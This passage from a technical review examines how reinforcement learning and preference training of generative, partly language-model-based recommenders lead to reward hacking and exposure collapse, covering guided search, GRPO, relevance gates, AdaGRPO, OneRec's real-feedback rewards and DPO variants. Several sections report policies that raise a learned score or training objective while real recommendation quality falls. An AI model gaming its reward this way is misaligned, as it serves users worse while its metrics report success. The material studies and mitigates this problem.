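The KL formula can also be used directly, with no reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues leave the generator's probabilities as they are and add a reward while it searches for items. At each code of a Semantic ID, their method ranks the options by

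log P(j) + R(j) / β

where P(j) is the generator's probability for code j and R(j) is the estimated value of choosing it. This is the logarithm of the KL optimum without the constant Z, which does not affect the ranking of codes that follow the same prefix.

Each β corresponds to a KL budget, and no other distribution within that budget of the generator has a higher expected reward than this one. In the shampoo example, the budget for β = 1 is 0.59 nats. Yang and colleagues prove that this distribution is optimal for a single choice of code, but beam search over several codes only approximates the best complete item.

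A small network attached to the generator estimates the reward. It receives the user's context, the codes chosen so far and a candidate code, and predicts the probability r of a good outcome, such as a click. The method converts r to log-odds, R = log(r / (1 − r)), so it can be added to a log probability. Training the reward network does not change the generator.

The timing matters because beam search discards options early. In the running example, the right item was (13, 72, 149). If the search drops the prefix (13, 72) because the generator gives it a low probability, reranking complete items later cannot recover the right one. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the reward at every code. Scoring all the options from every partial identifier works best but is slow, so the version they chose for production does this only for the first code. For later codes, it applies the reward only to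 a shortlist of the most probable options.

On Amazon beauty data, the method reached an HR@10 of 0.0827, compared with 0.0775 for the next best method tested. Accuracy was highest at a moderate β and fell without the reward. A second comparison, with GRPO, used live-streaming data from the video platform Kuaishou and started both methods from the same recommender. A separate ranking model already in use at Kuaishou predicted the clicks.

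| Method | Hit rate, top 604 | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 0.8266 | 0.05442 |
| GRPO | 0.8233 | 0.05548 |
| Guided search, click reward | 0.8229 | 0.05618 |

Guided search raised predicted clicks by 3.2%, compared with 1.9% for GRPO, with nearly the same loss in hit rate. Predicted clicks are a learned score, so the live test is better evidence. Over two weeks, click guidance raised the page's actual click rate by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. The choice of reward also has side effects that a team can see and reverse quickly. Guidance towards virtual gifts raised the predicted gift rate by almost 6% but lowered predicted clicks by 0.6%.

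The method's main advantage against exposure collapse is that no update from one user can carry over to another, because it applies the formula separately for each user and the generator never changes. A shared preference in R can still favour popular items, as the shampoo's rise to 56% at β = 1 shows, but this effect cannot build up over training.

Yang and colleagues' method of training the reward may also reduce that preference. On the Amazon data, the wrong answers used in training were other items from the same batch, where popular items appear more often. According to Cheng's analysis, this kind of sampling tends to cancel the popularity term in the score. This argument does not carry over directly to Kuaishou, where the wrong answers were streams that users had seen without responding.

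Yang and colleagues found that guided search selects more candidates with low generator probability and high predicted reward, but they did not measure coverage or count distinct items across users. A team could measure both by running the search with and without the reward on the same test users. It could also subtract item means from the reward R before adding it to the log probability. Neither step requires retraining the generator.

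## Checked rewards, relevance gates and real user feedback

KL penalties and guided search still apply the learned score to every user. Developers can instead limit where the score counts, or replace it with a record of what users did. These remedies make it harder to earn reward with irrelevant items, but most still give some advantage to items that nearly everyone likes.

### Checking outputs against a recorded choice

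The exact-match reward is hard to exploit because it involves no scorer, so a policy can raise it only by generating the items that users went on to choose. Each item still has a mean reward across all users, equal to its share of next choices, but this item mean is small compared with the reward for a correct prediction. If 1% of shoppers choose the shampoo next, its mean reward is 0.01, while a correct prediction earns 1.

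GRPO then penalizes most appearances of a popular item. In a group of sixteen with one correct item, the correct item's advantage is 3.87 and each wrong item's is −0.26. Among groups that contain a correct item, the shampoo's average advantage is therefore positive only if it is correct in more than a sixteenth of its appearances. If it is correct in one out of fifty, its average advantage is −0.18.

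The drawback of checked rewards is that most outputs receive none. *ReCast* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied training on OpenOneRec, a set of open models that the video company Kuaishou introduced in its *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025). After 20,000 steps, about 85% of groups of outputs still contained no correct item, and another 13% contained exactly one.

When a group of candidates has no correct item, ReCast replaces one of them with the item the user chose. It then reinforces only the correct item and suppresses only the closest wrong one, which it finds by comparing Semantic IDs. A wrong item scores 0.1 if it shares the correct item's first two codes, 0.01 if it shares only the first, and 0 otherwise. If the correct item is (13, 72, 149), ReCast suppresses (13, 72, 20) rather than (13, 201, 34). Across five tasks, ReCast raised the rate of correct first predictions by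 a relative 9% to 37% over OpenOneRec's usual training, although the 37% gain was only from 0.41% to 0.56%.

Because most groups need the repair, ReCast mostly imitates recorded choices and adds one penalty. The penalty depends on an item's similarity to the answer, so it often does not apply to a bestseller that is unlike the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but not exposure.

Sparse rewards are a particular problem when a policy has had little relevant training beforehand. When Tan and colleagues applied ReRe to Yelp reviews of local businesses, HR@10 was 0.0408 starting from an untuned language model and 0.0499 starting from one that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the gap to the small amount of such text in the model's pretraining data.

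### Penalising likely mistakes

ReRe's ranking term distinguishes between wrong items. Let ρ be a candidate's place when the group is in order of the policy's probabilities. A correct item still receives 1, and a wrong item receives

R_rank = −[1 / log(ρ + 1)] / Σ [1 / log(ρ_j + 1)]

where the sum runs over all the wrong items in the group. The penalties always add up to −1, and wrong items near the top get the largest share.

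Suppose the bearded shopper chose the beard oil, which the policy had ranked third of four.

| Candidate, in the policy's order | Exact match | Advantage | With ranking term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 0 | −0.58 | −0.49 | −0.83 |
| Hand cream | 0 | −0.58 | −0.31 | −0.52 |
| Beard oil | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.71 |
| Nail file | 0 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.36 |

GRPO pushes the policy towards the beard oil about as strongly as before, but it now suppresses the shampoo more than twice as strongly as the nail file. If the policy ranks a bestseller first for many users, the bestseller would receive this larger penalty for every user who chose something else. The term therefore penalizes universally liked items, but only to the extent that the policy already overrates them.

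As written, the formula also produces updates when no candidate is correct. With four wrong items, the advantages from first to last place are −1.64, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.95. Training would favour the nail file only because the policy had ranked it last. This would spread recommendations across more items without using any evidence about the shopper, so a team may prefer to switch the term off for groups with no correct item.

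On industrial products, the ranking term mainly improved the order of the list. ReRe's tests did not measure exposure across users. The best evidence on exposure is the rule-based control run by Li and colleagues, which increased variety for beauty products but slightly reduced it for sports products. That control combined both terms, so the ranking term's separate effect on exposure is unknown.

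### A recorded choice depends on what users saw

A user can choose an item only after coming across it. If the recommender is the only way to find products, then

P(chosen) = P(shown) · P(chosen | shown)

Suppose a shop shows the shampoo to half of its bearded shoppers, and 4% of those buy it. It shows the beard oil to 2%, but 30% of those buy it. The shampoo is then the recorded choice for 2% of bearded shoppers and the beard oil for 0.6%. An exact-match reward favours the shampoo by more than three to one, even though shoppers who see the beard oil are over seven times as likely to buy it.

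Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) similarly justifies a learned reward, arguing that a model that only imitates the videos users were shown in the past cannot get beyond the limits of the older system that selected them. A learned reward model can score a video the user never saw. But it usually learns from the same exposure data, and Xu and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable for rare and recently added products, for which recorded choices are also least informative.

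### Giving the score only to relevant items

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a generative recommender for JD.com's shopping app. A separate model predicts each user's preference for an item on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy could exploit this model with valid identifiers that scored reasonably well but had no connection to the user's interests. The developers changed the reward in two steps:

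1. Set the preference score to 0 unless the item's relevance score exceeds a small threshold.
2. If the user clicked or ordered the item, raise its reward to the highest in the group.

In this example, the shopper clicked the beard oil, and the engine oil fails the relevance test.

| Candidate | Preference score | After relevance gate | After click adjustment | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
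| Engine oil | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −1.70 |
| Hand cream | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Beard oil | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The engine oil no longer gets a reward, and the beard oil's reward rises to match the shampoo's but cannot exceed it. The shampoo still gets the highest reward for shoppers who clicked none of the candidates, because it is relevant to nearly everyone. The gate therefore removes the advantage of irrelevant items but not that of items nearly everyone likes.

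A team could combine the gate with per-item centering, but it would have to change the reward for irrelevant items. Centered scores are often negative, so an irrelevant item with a reward of 0 would beat a relevant item that scored slightly below its own mean.

The offline results show reward hacking and a fix that worked. Both reinforcement-learning runs in this table also include an imitation loss on clicked and ordered items, which is used instead of a KL penalty to keep the policy close to real user behaviour.

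| Training | HR@50 | Predicted preference for first item | Invalid identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.7192 | 0.1027 | 4.96% |
| Reinforcement learning, no gate | 0.7016 | 0.1067 | 1.96% |
| Reinforcement learning with gate | 0.7438 | 0.1212 | 2.68% |

Predicted preference rose both with and without the gate, but accuracy rose with it and fell without it. The ungated policy produced the fewest invalid identifiers, so valid output did not indicate good recommendations. Zou and colleagues do not define the relevance score, which makes it hard to judge how strict the gate is or to reproduce it.

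In a month-long live test, the fine-tuned model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over JD.com's existing system. Reinforcement learning brought the gains to 9.5% and 8.7%. Exposure of rarely bought items rose by 10%, and clicks on them by 16%. The figures for rarely bought items are encouraging, but there is no separate result for the fine-tuned model, so the gate may not have contributed to the improvement. They also do not show how many different items users saw.

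### Using the score only where it seems reliable

AdaGRPO, a later JD.com method, turns reinforcement learning on or off for each training sample. Xu and colleagues first tested whether a production ranking model was a useful scorer. They generated 50 candidates per user and compared where the policy and the ranker placed the item the user chose. Its average position was 15.8 for the policy and 15.3 for the ranker, so overall the ranker added almost nothing.

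The ranker was more useful when the policy had placed the chosen item outside its top third, moving the item from position 30.1 to 18.7 on average. Part of this gain comes from selecting cases where the policy did badly, since even a random order would give an average position of about 25. The rest suggests that the ranker has useful information about difficult cases.

AdaGRPO applies the following rule to each sample:

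1. Generate 50 candidates and add the item the user chose.
2. Order them by the policy's probability. The sample passes the difficulty test if the chosen item is below 16th place.
3. Add five candidates generated for other users, and order everything by the ranker's score. The sample passes the reliability test if the chosen item is in the top 16 and all five added candidates are below 45th place.
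4. If the sample passes both tests, train on the imitation loss plus the GRPO loss. Otherwise, train on the imitation loss alone.

In the preliminary analysis, only 11.6% of samples met both conditions.

The reliability test is meant to detect rankers that cannot tell relevant items from irrelevant ones, but it may also detect some of the shared preference. A policy generates universally liked items for many users, so the five added candidates are likely to include some. If the 1% of items with the highest means are as common among the policy's outputs as in Li and colleagues' data, five random candidates would include at least one of them 63% to 82% of the time. If the ranker also scores that item highly for the current user, the sample fails the test.

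This reduces how often a shared preference affects training but does not correct the score. In a sample that passes, up to fifteen candidates can outscore the chosen item, and GRPO still reinforces a high-scoring shampoo.

The table shows results at the end of training.

| Training | HR@10 | HR@50 | Invalid identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
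| GRPO with imitation on every sample | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, difficulty test only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
| AdaGRPO, both tests | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

Plain GRPO raised the ranker's average click score for the top ten from 0.198 to 0.216 while accuracy fell. AdaGRPO avoided that loss, and most of its improvement over the fixed mixture came from the difficulty test. The size of that improvement is uncertain. When Xu and colleagues split the test users into five equal groups by difficulty, the improvement averaged only 0.05 percentage points across the groups, compared with 0.57 in the overall results. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

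The training set was also small, with about 175,000 histories from one week. Accuracy dropped sharply when the team tried standard GRPO on more data, and they leave training AdaGRPO on larger datasets as an open problem.

In a live test lasting about a week, AdaGRPO raised click-through by 0.27% and the number of product categories shown by 0.25%. Category counts are a weak check for exposure collapse, because a policy could cover more categories while showing everyone the same bestseller from each.

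### From predicted to observed responses

Kuaishou's first OneRec model used a learned preference score that combined predictions of watching, liking, commenting and other actions. In earlier tests with predicted viewing as the only reward, taking candidates from the policy as it trained, instead of from the pretrained model, raised predicted viewing by 5.6% but time spent in the app by only 0.04%. The developers attributed the difference to "slight reward hacking".

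They also found that a checkable rule can fail if it covers only some of the output. Reinforcement learning had pushed the share of valid identifiers below 50%, so they added a reward for validity. When they applied it to the five most probable of 128 candidates, those five quickly became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. Applying it to five random candidates instead eventually brought overall validity to 95%.

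Another problem was closer to exposure collapse. Without additional filters, OneRec showed many more videos from viral content farms, which mostly repost and re-edit existing clips. When the share of these videos exceeded a set limit, the developers multiplied the videos' preference scores by a factor between 0 and 1. This cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% and kept watch time stable. The correction can reduce the advantage of widely appealing videos, but only in a class that someone has already identified. It also applies the same factor to every video in that class, regardless of how much a video's appeal varies between viewers.

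The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains why the company then turned to real user feedback. Generating and scoring new candidates took so much computation that the developers could do it for only 1% of users, and a policy could still exploit the scorer. By this time OneRec handled a quarter of the traffic, so the developers had enough user responses to its own recommendations to train on.

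Watch time is the most plentiful response, but longer videos naturally get more of it. OneRec-V2 adjusts for this in three steps:

1. Group the user's past videos by length, with wider ranges for longer videos.
2. Find what share of past watch times in the same group were no longer than the current one.
3. Give an advantage of +1 to videos whose share is in the top quarter of the training batch, −1 to any video the user marked as disliked, and 0 to the rest.

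Suppose a user watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, after watching videos of similar length for 10, 20, 30 and 55 seconds. The result is 3/4. If the user watches 40 seconds of a ten-minute video, and past watch times for that length were 30, 90, 200 and 400 seconds, the result is 1/4.

The developers compared this rule with the learned reward in live tests on Kuaishou's main app. All changes are relative to the first OneRec model.

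| Measure | Learned reward | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

User feedback did better on time in the app by only 0.03 percentage points, well below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant. The learned reward did much better on likes, comments and forwards, as expected, since it included those actions and the feedback rule mostly measured watch time. Because the two rewards differ in both source and goal, the comparison cannot show that real feedback is better in itself.

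It mattered more which system had made the recommendations that users were responding to. Comments fell by 5.0% when the developers trained only on responses to the older system's recommendations, but rose by 6.4% when they included responses to OneRec's own.

### Popular items under real feedback

Real feedback corrects a scorer's overestimates, because a video that people skip earns no reward. But OneRec-V2's rule adjusts for the viewer and the video's length, not for its general appeal, so a video that most people watch to the end can receive +1 from most of them.

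The number of updates also depends on exposure. Suppose a popular video reaches a million people and ranks in the top quarter for 30% of them, while a niche video reaches a thousand and ranks in the top quarter for 60%. The popular video gets 300,000 positive updates and the niche video gets 600. Skipped videos get 0, so the popular video's 700,000 weaker responses do not count against it unless viewers explicitly dislike it.

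In one test of OneRec-V2, newly uploaded videos lost exposure. In a small group where the new model handled every request, likes rose by 15% and comments by 29% on the main app, but views of new videos fell by 45% there and by 37% on Kuaishou's Lite app. A measure called cluster density also rose, by 12% and 8% respectively, and the developers described both trends as concerning. The test changed the model's architecture and its share of traffic as well as the reward, so it does not show that real feedback caused the loss. Still, a reward based only on videos people have seen does not directly support new ones.

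Later systems use several kinds of reward. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) finds that deployed generative recommenders use learned scores, direct feedback and task-specific rules. The exact-match rule treats every unchosen item as wrong, which *OneRec-Think* (2026) addresses with a reward that allows for several suitable items. A Netflix system also called *GenRec* (2026) uses learned scores only to weight actual engagements, so an item cannot gain from a high score alone, although popular titles still have more engagements to weight.

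Another Netflix system, *GenPage* (2026), gives a negative reward to a title that a user saw and abandoned. This partly offsets the advantage of wide exposure. If 1,000 people see a title, 100 enjoy it and 900 abandon it, rewards of +1 and −0.1 add up to 10, compared with 100 if abandonment counted as 0. A title that most people enjoy would still receive a much higher total.

Removing that advantage would require subtracting each title's average response among the people who saw it, as centering does for a learned score. If 60% of viewers enjoy a title and enjoyment counts as 1, the reward would be 0.4 for a viewer who enjoys it and −0.6 for one who does not. These rewards average zero, so recommending the title would be rewarded on average only if it went to viewers who were more likely than average to enjoy it. The average would be unreliable for a title that few people had seen. The published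 tests of OneRec-V2 do not include this correction.

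## Training on preferred and rejected items instead of scores

A team can also train on recorded choices without turning them into rewards. Each training example consists of a user's history, an item the user chose and an item to reject, and training makes the chosen item more likely relative to the rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which was developed to train language models on people's preferences between answers. DPO needs no scorer, but a policy can still improve on its training objective while its recommendations get worse. The choice of rejected items can also make the policy favour bestsellers.

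### The reward implied by the policy

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward, with π as the policy and π_ref as the reference model, gives

r(i) = β · log(π(i) / π_ref(i)) + β · log Z

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, call the first term the implicit reward. It is positive for items that training has made more likely and negative for items it has made less likely. As before, Z cancels when one compares two items for the same user. For a chosen item c and a rejected item d, DPO minimises

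L = −log σ(m), where m = β · log(π(c) / π_ref(c)) − β · log(π(d) / π_ref(d))

Here σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), and m is the margin between the two implicit rewards. Suppose the bearded shopper chose the beard oil, the rejected item is the shampoo, and β is 1. The table compares the reference model with two policies that training might produce.

| Model | Beard oil (chosen) | Shampoo (rejected) | All other items | Margin | Loss |
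|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.61 | 0.18 |

Policy A has raised the probability of the beard oil by half and halved that of the shampoo, so its margin m is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or 1.10. The next update on this pair is weighted by β · σ(−m), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25.

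### How the margin can grow while rankings get worse

Policy A has less than half the reference model's loss, but it recommends the shampoo more often than the beard oil. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) traces this problem to the reference model. DPO measures improvement over the reference, so if the reference strongly prefers the rejected item, a policy can reach a low loss while still preferring that item. The paper proposes alternative losses that never set a negative target for the margin.

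Policy B has the lowest loss of the three, although the beard oil is half as likely as it was at the start. The margin grew because the shampoo's probability fell even more. The probability taken from the two products went to the rest of the catalogue, and the loss for this pair is the same whether that probability went to suitable products or to a bestseller.

Tan and colleagues looked for this kind of reward hacking in S-DPO, the version of DPO that Chen, Tan and colleagues developed for recommendation. S-DPO compares the chosen item with several randomly drawn items at once:

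L = −log [ exp r(c) / (exp r(c) + Σ exp r(d)) ]

where r is the implicit reward and the sum runs over the rejected items. With one rejected item, this is ordinary DPO. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters and then trained it for one pass with S-DPO, using three rejected items per example and a β of 0.1. During training they plotted the average margin beside NDCG@10. On industrial products, the two were misaligned, much as accuracy and the learned rewards had been in their other experiments. On toys they agreed better, but NDCG@10 changed too little to confirm that the margin was tracking it.

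Two training curves are limited evidence, but they cast doubt on the common practice of judging these methods by the implicit rewards they give chosen items. The paper that introduced S-DPO, which shares several authors with the later study, had presented better implicit rewards for chosen items as one of the method's advantages.

In *Dynamic Position Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DMPO, which compares the chosen item's implicit reward with the average over the rejected items. Beyond a certain number of rejected items, accuracy dropped sharply while the training loss kept falling. During training, the share of rejected items to which the model assigned at least as high a probability as the chosen item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

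This can happen because the loss averages the rejected items' implicit rewards. Suppose an example has twenty rejected items and β is 1. Training lowers the rewards of nineteen obviously unsuitable items to −4, but the reward of the twentieth, a bestseller, rises to 2. The average is −3.7, so if the chosen item's reward stays at 0, the loss is only 0.02, even though the bestseller is now more than seven times as likely as before. S-DPO is less vulnerable because it divides the downward push among the rejected items in proportion to exp r(d). In this example, the bestseller would receive 95% of it.

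That protection depends on how much an item's probability has risen since training began. At the start every implicit reward is 0, so S-DPO pushes all the rejected items down equally, including one that the SFT model already recommends far too often. Chen, Tan and colleagues note that the implicit reward reflects absolute preference when the reference model treats all items about equally, which a fine-tuned recommender does not do.

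Hu and colleagues' remedy, DynamicPO, compares the chosen item only with difficult rejected items. If the policy assigns any rejected items a higher likelihood than the chosen item, training uses only those. Otherwise, DynamicPO sorts the rejected items into three clusters by likelihood and uses the most likely cluster. It also lowers β for the hardest comparisons, so the policy can move further from the reference. DynamicPO improved accuracy on music, book and game data when the model had to pick the correct item from 21 candidates. These tests don't measure whether the model would recommend the same few items to everyone.

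### Why random rejected items favour bestsellers

Popular items appear often among the preferred items. Rejected items drawn at random from the catalogue are mostly unpopular, because most of the catalogue is unpopular. A policy can therefore get many of the comparisons right by learning which items are popular, without learning much about the user.

The optimum of the DPO loss makes this precise. For users with a given history, let P(i) be the probability that they choose item i and Q(i) the probability that the team draws it as a rejected item. Item a is then chosen against b with probability P(a) · Q(b), and b against a with probability P(b) · Q(a). The loss is lowest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals a's share of these comparisons, which means that

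r(a) − r(b) = log(P(a) / Q(a)) − log(P(b) / Q(b))

Substituting the implicit reward gives the best policy:

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · (P(i) / Q(i))^(1/β)

S-DPO has the same optimum if it draws its rejected items independently. If the draws are uniform, Q is the same for every item and cancels. Popularity stays in P, as it stayed in the scores of the CTR head that Li and colleagues trained against uniform draws.

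Popularity also counts twice, because π_ref has already learned it from past choices. Suppose similar shoppers choose the shampoo 4% of the time and the beard oil 2%, and the SFT model reproduces these figures exactly. Its odds of recommending the shampoo over the beard oil are 2 to 1. At the DPO optimum they become 4 to 1 with β = 1, and 2,048 to 1 with β = 0.1. One pass over the data would end far short of 2,048 to 1, but training pushes the odds in that direction.

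If the SFT model is accurate for every user, this sharpening alone does not change any user's top-ranked item. Top-ranked items would become less varied across users if the policy learned general popularity faster than individual taste, as seems to happen with GRPO.

The number of examples makes that plausible. Tan and colleagues' industrial data have 36,259 training examples and 3,685 items, so with three uniform draws per example, each item would be rejected about 30 times. The combined push down on the three rejected items equals the push up on the chosen item, so at the start of training those 30 rejections roughly offset ten choices. An item that users chose 200 times therefore gains overall, while an item they chose twice loses. The policy learns about popularity from the whole dataset, but it has only two examples from which to learn who wants the second item.

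### Rejecting the model's own recommendations

The developers of SPRec, one of the methods in Tan and colleagues' comparison, also found that DPO biases a recommender towards a few items. Their remedy is self-play, in which the model's own recommendations serve as the rejected items. Each round has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on items that users chose.
2. Train it with DPO, using those choices as the chosen items and the previous round's recommendations as the rejected ones.

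An item that the model recommends too often now appears often among the rejected items. Suppose the model recommends the shampoo 8% of the time, although similar shoppers choose it only 4% of the time, and recommends the beard oil at the correct rate of 2%. The shampoo turns up as the rejected item twice as often as it turns up as the chosen one, while the beard oil appears equally often in both roles. If the rejected items are random samples from the reference model, Q equals π_ref and the optimum becomes

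π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · (P(i) / π_ref(i))^(1/β)

With β = 1, π_ref cancels and the policy matches what shoppers choose, so the odds of shampoo to beard oil fall from 4 to 1 to the correct 2 to 1. Smaller values of β overcorrect. With β = 0.1, which Tan and colleagues used for SPRec, the odds at the optimum are 256 to 1 in favour of the beard oil. Short rounds of training keep the policy away from this extreme, and the fine-tuning step should move it back towards shoppers' actual choices.

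The table gives Tan and colleagues' accuracy results, with HR@10 followed by NDCG@10. D³ is a fine-tuned model that uses no rejected items but adds a traditional recommender's scores when it generates its list. The ReRe row shows the version that starts from supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Toys | Industrial | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 0.0940, 0.0612 | 0.1500, 0.1082 | 0.0492, 0.0249 |
| S-DPO | 0.0897, 0.0578 | 0.1524, 0.1082 | 0.0467, 0.0233 |
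| SPRec | 0.0920, 0.0602 | 0.1525, 0.1139 | 0.0489, 0.0247 |
| ReRe | 0.0992, 0.0679 | 0.1546, 0.1113 | 0.0499, 0.0265 |

SPRec matched or beat S-DPO on every measure, by at most about 5%. Some of this gain may come from SPRec's repeated fine-tuning rather than its source of rejected items, since the methods differ in both. D³, which uses no rejected items, did slightly better than SPRec on toys and Yelp. SPRec's developers report that it improves fairness as well as accuracy, but this comparison did not measure exposure, so it cannot show how much variety self-play restores.

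Tan and colleagues argue that SPRec's rejected items are still out of date, because they come from a frozen copy of the model while the policy keeps changing. They attribute part of ReRe's higher accuracy to its use of candidates from the current policy, although ReRe also differs from SPRec in its reward and objective.

Training a model to reject its own recommendations has a downside if many of them are good. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen and colleagues trained a recommender for office products with DPO and changed only the source of the rejected items. When the rejected items came from the SFT model's beam search, the share of users whose next item was in the top 500 fell by 4.1 percentage points, or about 200 of 4,866 test cases, and accuracy at the top of the list did not improve. When they were drawn uniformly from the catalogue, this share stayed about the same (+0.3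 points), but the share for lists of intermediate length fell by up to 2.2 points.

Using beam search to pick rejected items can cause plausible items to be rejected much too often. Suppose the search returns sixteen items and each has an equal 6.25% chance of being the rejected one. An item in the beam that similar users choose 2% of the time is then rejected about three times as often as it is chosen. An item just outside the beam is never rejected and can overtake it in the model's ranking. Sampling from the model's full distribution would reject items in closer proportion to how often the model recommends them.

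A team could instead draw rejected items in proportion to their overall popularity. This would cancel the popularity term, as it does when training a scorer, without concentrating the penalties on the items most plausible for each user. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes preference-trained recommenders that kept improving on their objective while recommendation quality stalled or declined. The researchers attribute this to a common training behaviour that steers models towards the wrong objective. Their method, SIRIUS, adds training signals that help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones, so that it does not focus too narrowly on a small set of comparisons. They report consistently better recommendations on several benchmarks.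 The idea fits the example of policy B, where a comparison between two products placed no limit on what happened to the rest of the catalogue.

### How this differs from exploiting a separate scorer

A team can measure each item's mean score under a frozen scorer before training and correct for it. DPO's implicit reward is zero for every item at the start and changes with the policy, so the team has to examine the training pairs instead. Counting how often each item appears as chosen and as rejected would show which items will gain probability regardless of the user.

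After training, the team can apply the same decomposition as for a scorer by averaging β · log(π / π_ref) for each item over a fixed set of user histories. A high average means training has made the item more likely for most users. This would help show whether a narrower set of first choices comes from a shared preference, and it requires only the probabilities from the trained and reference models.

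Under GRPO, the policy generates the outputs that the scorer grades, so it can find and reinforce an output that the scorer overrates. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it never rewards outputs that the policy discovers during training. Its main danger is that the policy learns a shortcut present in the pairs, or that probability drifts to items outside them. Self-play restores some of the feedback between the model's outputs and its training, but it uses those outputs only as rejected items.

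In Tan and colleagues' tests on industrial products, S-DPO was far more accurate than the policy trained on SASRec's scores. This suggests that hacking the implicit reward did less damage, but the two runs apparently started from different models. The exposure experiments that Li and colleagues ran on collaborative rewards also have no DPO counterpart. A comparable test would start each run from the same SFT model, use a different type of rejected item in each (uniformly sampled, popularity-weighted or self-generated), and count the distinct top-1 items afterward. Swapping the chosen and rejected items in a random half of the pairs could serve as a control like Li and colleagues' random reward, since it removes the preference signal but keeps the training procedure the same.
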